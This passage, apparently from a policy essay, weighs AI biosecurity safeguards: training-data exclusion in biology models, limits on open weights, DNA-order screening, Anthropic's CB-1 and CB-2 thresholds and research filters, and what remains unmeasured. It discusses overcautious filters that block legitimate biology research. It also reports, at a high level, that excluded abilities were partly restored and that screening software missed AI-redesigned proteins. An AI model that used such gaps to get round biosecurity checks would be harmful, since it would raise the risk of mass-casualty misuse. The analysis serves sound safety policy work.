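Slow approval matters less for most drug research, which takes years, than for a security team facing an attack that day. But in an epidemic, scientists with no previous reason to join the scheme might suddenly need it, so a developer should decide in advance how to approve them quickly.

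### What design tools learn and who may download them

Biological design tools mostly work with sequences and cannot refuse requests. Their makers can instead leave dangerous data out of training, as Evo 2's makers did with data on viruses that infect humans.

Removing hazardous data from a model's training set gives real but partial protection. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored a modest part of Evo 2's missing ability, enough to help identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Testers also found that ESM3, a protein model, could often reconstruct known hazardous proteins even though its makers had removed such sequences from its training data.

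Excluding human viruses from a model's training data mainly burdens virologists. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A model trained without human virus data is a poor starting point for this work. A competent laboratory could put the missing data back, which limits the harm to research but also weakens the safeguard. The exclusion therefore mainly stops people without the skill to restore the data, who are also the people least able to use a design tool.

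A narrower version would exclude only the viruses or the kinds of data that matter most for a pandemic. But a model can infer some of the excluded information from harmless material, so developers would have to test the finished model to find out whether excluding a short list of viruses had removed the dangerous ability.

Limits on open release would protect more, because the developer keeps control of the weights. They would also change how academic biology works. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools it examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open component, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was. Many makers seem to publish out of habit, without weighing the danger.

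These figures support a limit, but they also show that one country's limit would achieve little. Many dangerous tools are already public, so a new rule could withhold only abilities that go beyond them, and developers in dozens of other countries could ignore it.

Openness lets people other than a biology model's owner improve it. Working only from public source code, Mythos 5.1 made seven open biology models run up to 2.5 times as fast with identical results. Anthropic estimates that this would cut computing costs by 30–60% on some common analyses. The work would normally take specialist engineers weeks, and academic laboratories often can't afford that.

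A narrower rule would restrict a tool only after tests showed a dangerous ability. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that more than 100 people, many of them academic developers, have promised to test their systems before release. The signatories did not define which abilities would count as dangerous, so a developer could keep the promise and still release any system.

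### Screening DNA orders

Synthesis screening restricts people only when they try to turn a design into physical DNA. Most researchers never order anything on a seller's list of worrying sequences, so they mainly have to prove their identity. The burden is heavier for sellers and for laboratories that study pathogens, because those laboratories' orders are likely to need a closer look.

A team led by Wittmann found that sellers' software did not reliably recognise dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The team told those responsible for the software before publishing, and revised versions caught far more of these proteins, though the researchers expect to need better tools soon. Sellers can at least update their software, which nobody can do for a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

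Screening also has gaps because a seller doesn't know what a customer has bought elsewhere, and laboratory machines that print DNA on site may involve no outside seller. Chan and colleagues recommend that suppliers share information and that screening be built into the machines. Both would raise costs, and shared records would expose companies' unpublished research. A system called SecureDNA reduces that exposure by comparing an order with a list of hazards without revealing either to the other side.

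Voluntary screening also puts careful sellers at a disadvantage. Checking every order raises their costs, and a suspicious customer can go to a rival that checks none. A law would remove this disadvantage among the companies it covers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. It would do little about suppliers abroad unless other countries adopted similar rules.

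The June 2026 open letter asked for such a mandate. According to the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), the signatories included leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. They argued that a lack of knowledge has held malicious users back, and that rapid progress in AI may change that. The AI leaders were asking another industry to pay for screening against a danger that their own products may increase. Their advice is still good, because screening works whichever chatbot an attacker used, if any, as long as the plan depends on buying DNA. Of these measures, screening comes closest to passing all three steps of the proportionality test.

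### Two ways to narrow the restrictions

Pannu and colleagues, who include Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, published their proposal for narrowly targeted measures in *PLOS Computational Biology* in 2025. They want developers and governments to test first for abilities that could help create something contagious enough to cause a pandemic in people, or a similar event in animals, plants or the environment. Tests for toxins and agents that don't spread would come later, because their harm is self-limiting.

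They also want tests to look for abilities instead of named pathogens. A list is a clear rule, but it misses the danger of someone moving a trait from one organism to another. A test might check whether a model can predict what makes viruses in general spread better. Developers would set a threshold in advance and say what they would do if a model exceeded it, such as restricting access. Scientists had by then fully demonstrated only one of the worrying abilities that the paper lists as examples.

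The proposal concerns tests, so applying it to filters would extend it. A filter built on the same principle would concentrate on contagious agents and let through more questions about venom and toxins, relying on the model's ordinary refusals to stop openly harmful ones. This would help research like the work that led to captopril, but it would also increase the risk of a poisoning that kills dozens or hundreds. Such a filter would be harder to build, because software can detect a virus's name more easily than it can determine an experiment's purpose, and it might still make many mistakes.

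Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if it can substitute for rare expertise or greatly speed up people who have it.

In its summary of the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold and judges that it has not reached CB-2. It draws the same conclusions about two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but gives them looser safeguards.

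| Model | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Do the safeguards also limit biology research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Treated as reached | Not reached | No |
| Opus 5.5 | Treated as reached | Not reached | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | Treated as reached | Not reached | Yes, outside trusted access |

Since all four models have the same formal status, something other than the two thresholds must determine which filter each one gets. Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 is far better than Sonnet 5.5 at work relevant to new weapons, so it appears to use the broader filter as a safety margin below CB-2. It has grounds for a margin, since in June it called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it hasn't said at what level of ability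 the margin begins, which determines whether a working biologist can use the model. If Anthropic published a threshold between the existing two, scientists would know what to expect and outsiders could object.

The verdict also depends heavily on Anthropic's judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges the company to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups, run more tests with people and commission independent assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May. Developers should want better tests too, because the results might show that a broad filter is unnecessary.

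How much restrictions on biology hinder legitimate work depends partly on which threshold they target. A filter for CB-1 has to stop people with little training from getting help with known weapons, and most professionals can do their work without asking a chatbot for that. A filter for CB-2 has to stop skilled people from doing new and dangerous work, which looks very much like legitimate research, so it is bound to hinder that research seriously. The threat it addresses has also been tested less, since the laboratory trials so far have studied novices.

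The PLOS proposal and Anthropic's thresholds classify biological risks differently. An attempt to recreate a known pandemic virus would be a top priority under the PLOS proposal but would fall under Anthropic's lower threshold. A new toxin that can't spread would fall under the higher one. If severity is the main reason for treating biology separately, contagiousness is the better dividing line, because an agent has to spread to start a pandemic but doesn't have to be new. Anthropic could combine the two approaches by keeping the broad research filter for work on contagious agents and relaxing it for the rest. It would then need to cover chemical weapons separately, since its thresholds group them with biological ones.

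### What nobody has measured

Some of the most important figures don't appear to exist, at least in public:

- the share of legitimate research questions that the current filters block, and the share of dangerous ones that they miss;
- the number of projects that scientists have delayed, moved to another model or abandoned because of a filter;
- the number of honest applicants that trusted access schemes turn away or never reach;
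- the value of the vaccine and drug research that design tools could have supported if their makers had not left out viral data;
- the number of attacks that any of these measures has prevented.

The number of attacks that filters prevent may never be known, because an attacker who gives up rarely tells anyone why. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, also told the Financial Times, in the article that The Irish Times reprinted, that scientists don't yet agree on how much risk AI poses in biology. Nobody can therefore reliably calculate a filter's benefit and weigh it against the drawbacks.

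The drawbacks are easier to study. Anthropic could remove users' names from a random sample of blocked questions, have independent biologists review them, and publish how many the biologists thought harmless. Anthropic could also have them review a sample of answered questions to estimate what the filter misses, though dangerous questions are so rare that the sample would have to be very large or include planted tests.

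Anthropic plans to admit more scientists to its trusted access scheme for the life sciences, which offers a better opportunity to measure how much the filter hinders research. It probably can't admit them all at once, so it could choose the order by lottery among applicants who had passed the checks. After six months, it could compare how many experiments had been finished, and how many had worked, among those who got Mythos 5.1 early and those still waiting. The lottery wouldn't add to the overall wait, and it would give the first direct estimate of how much the filter hinders the people who most need the model for biology.
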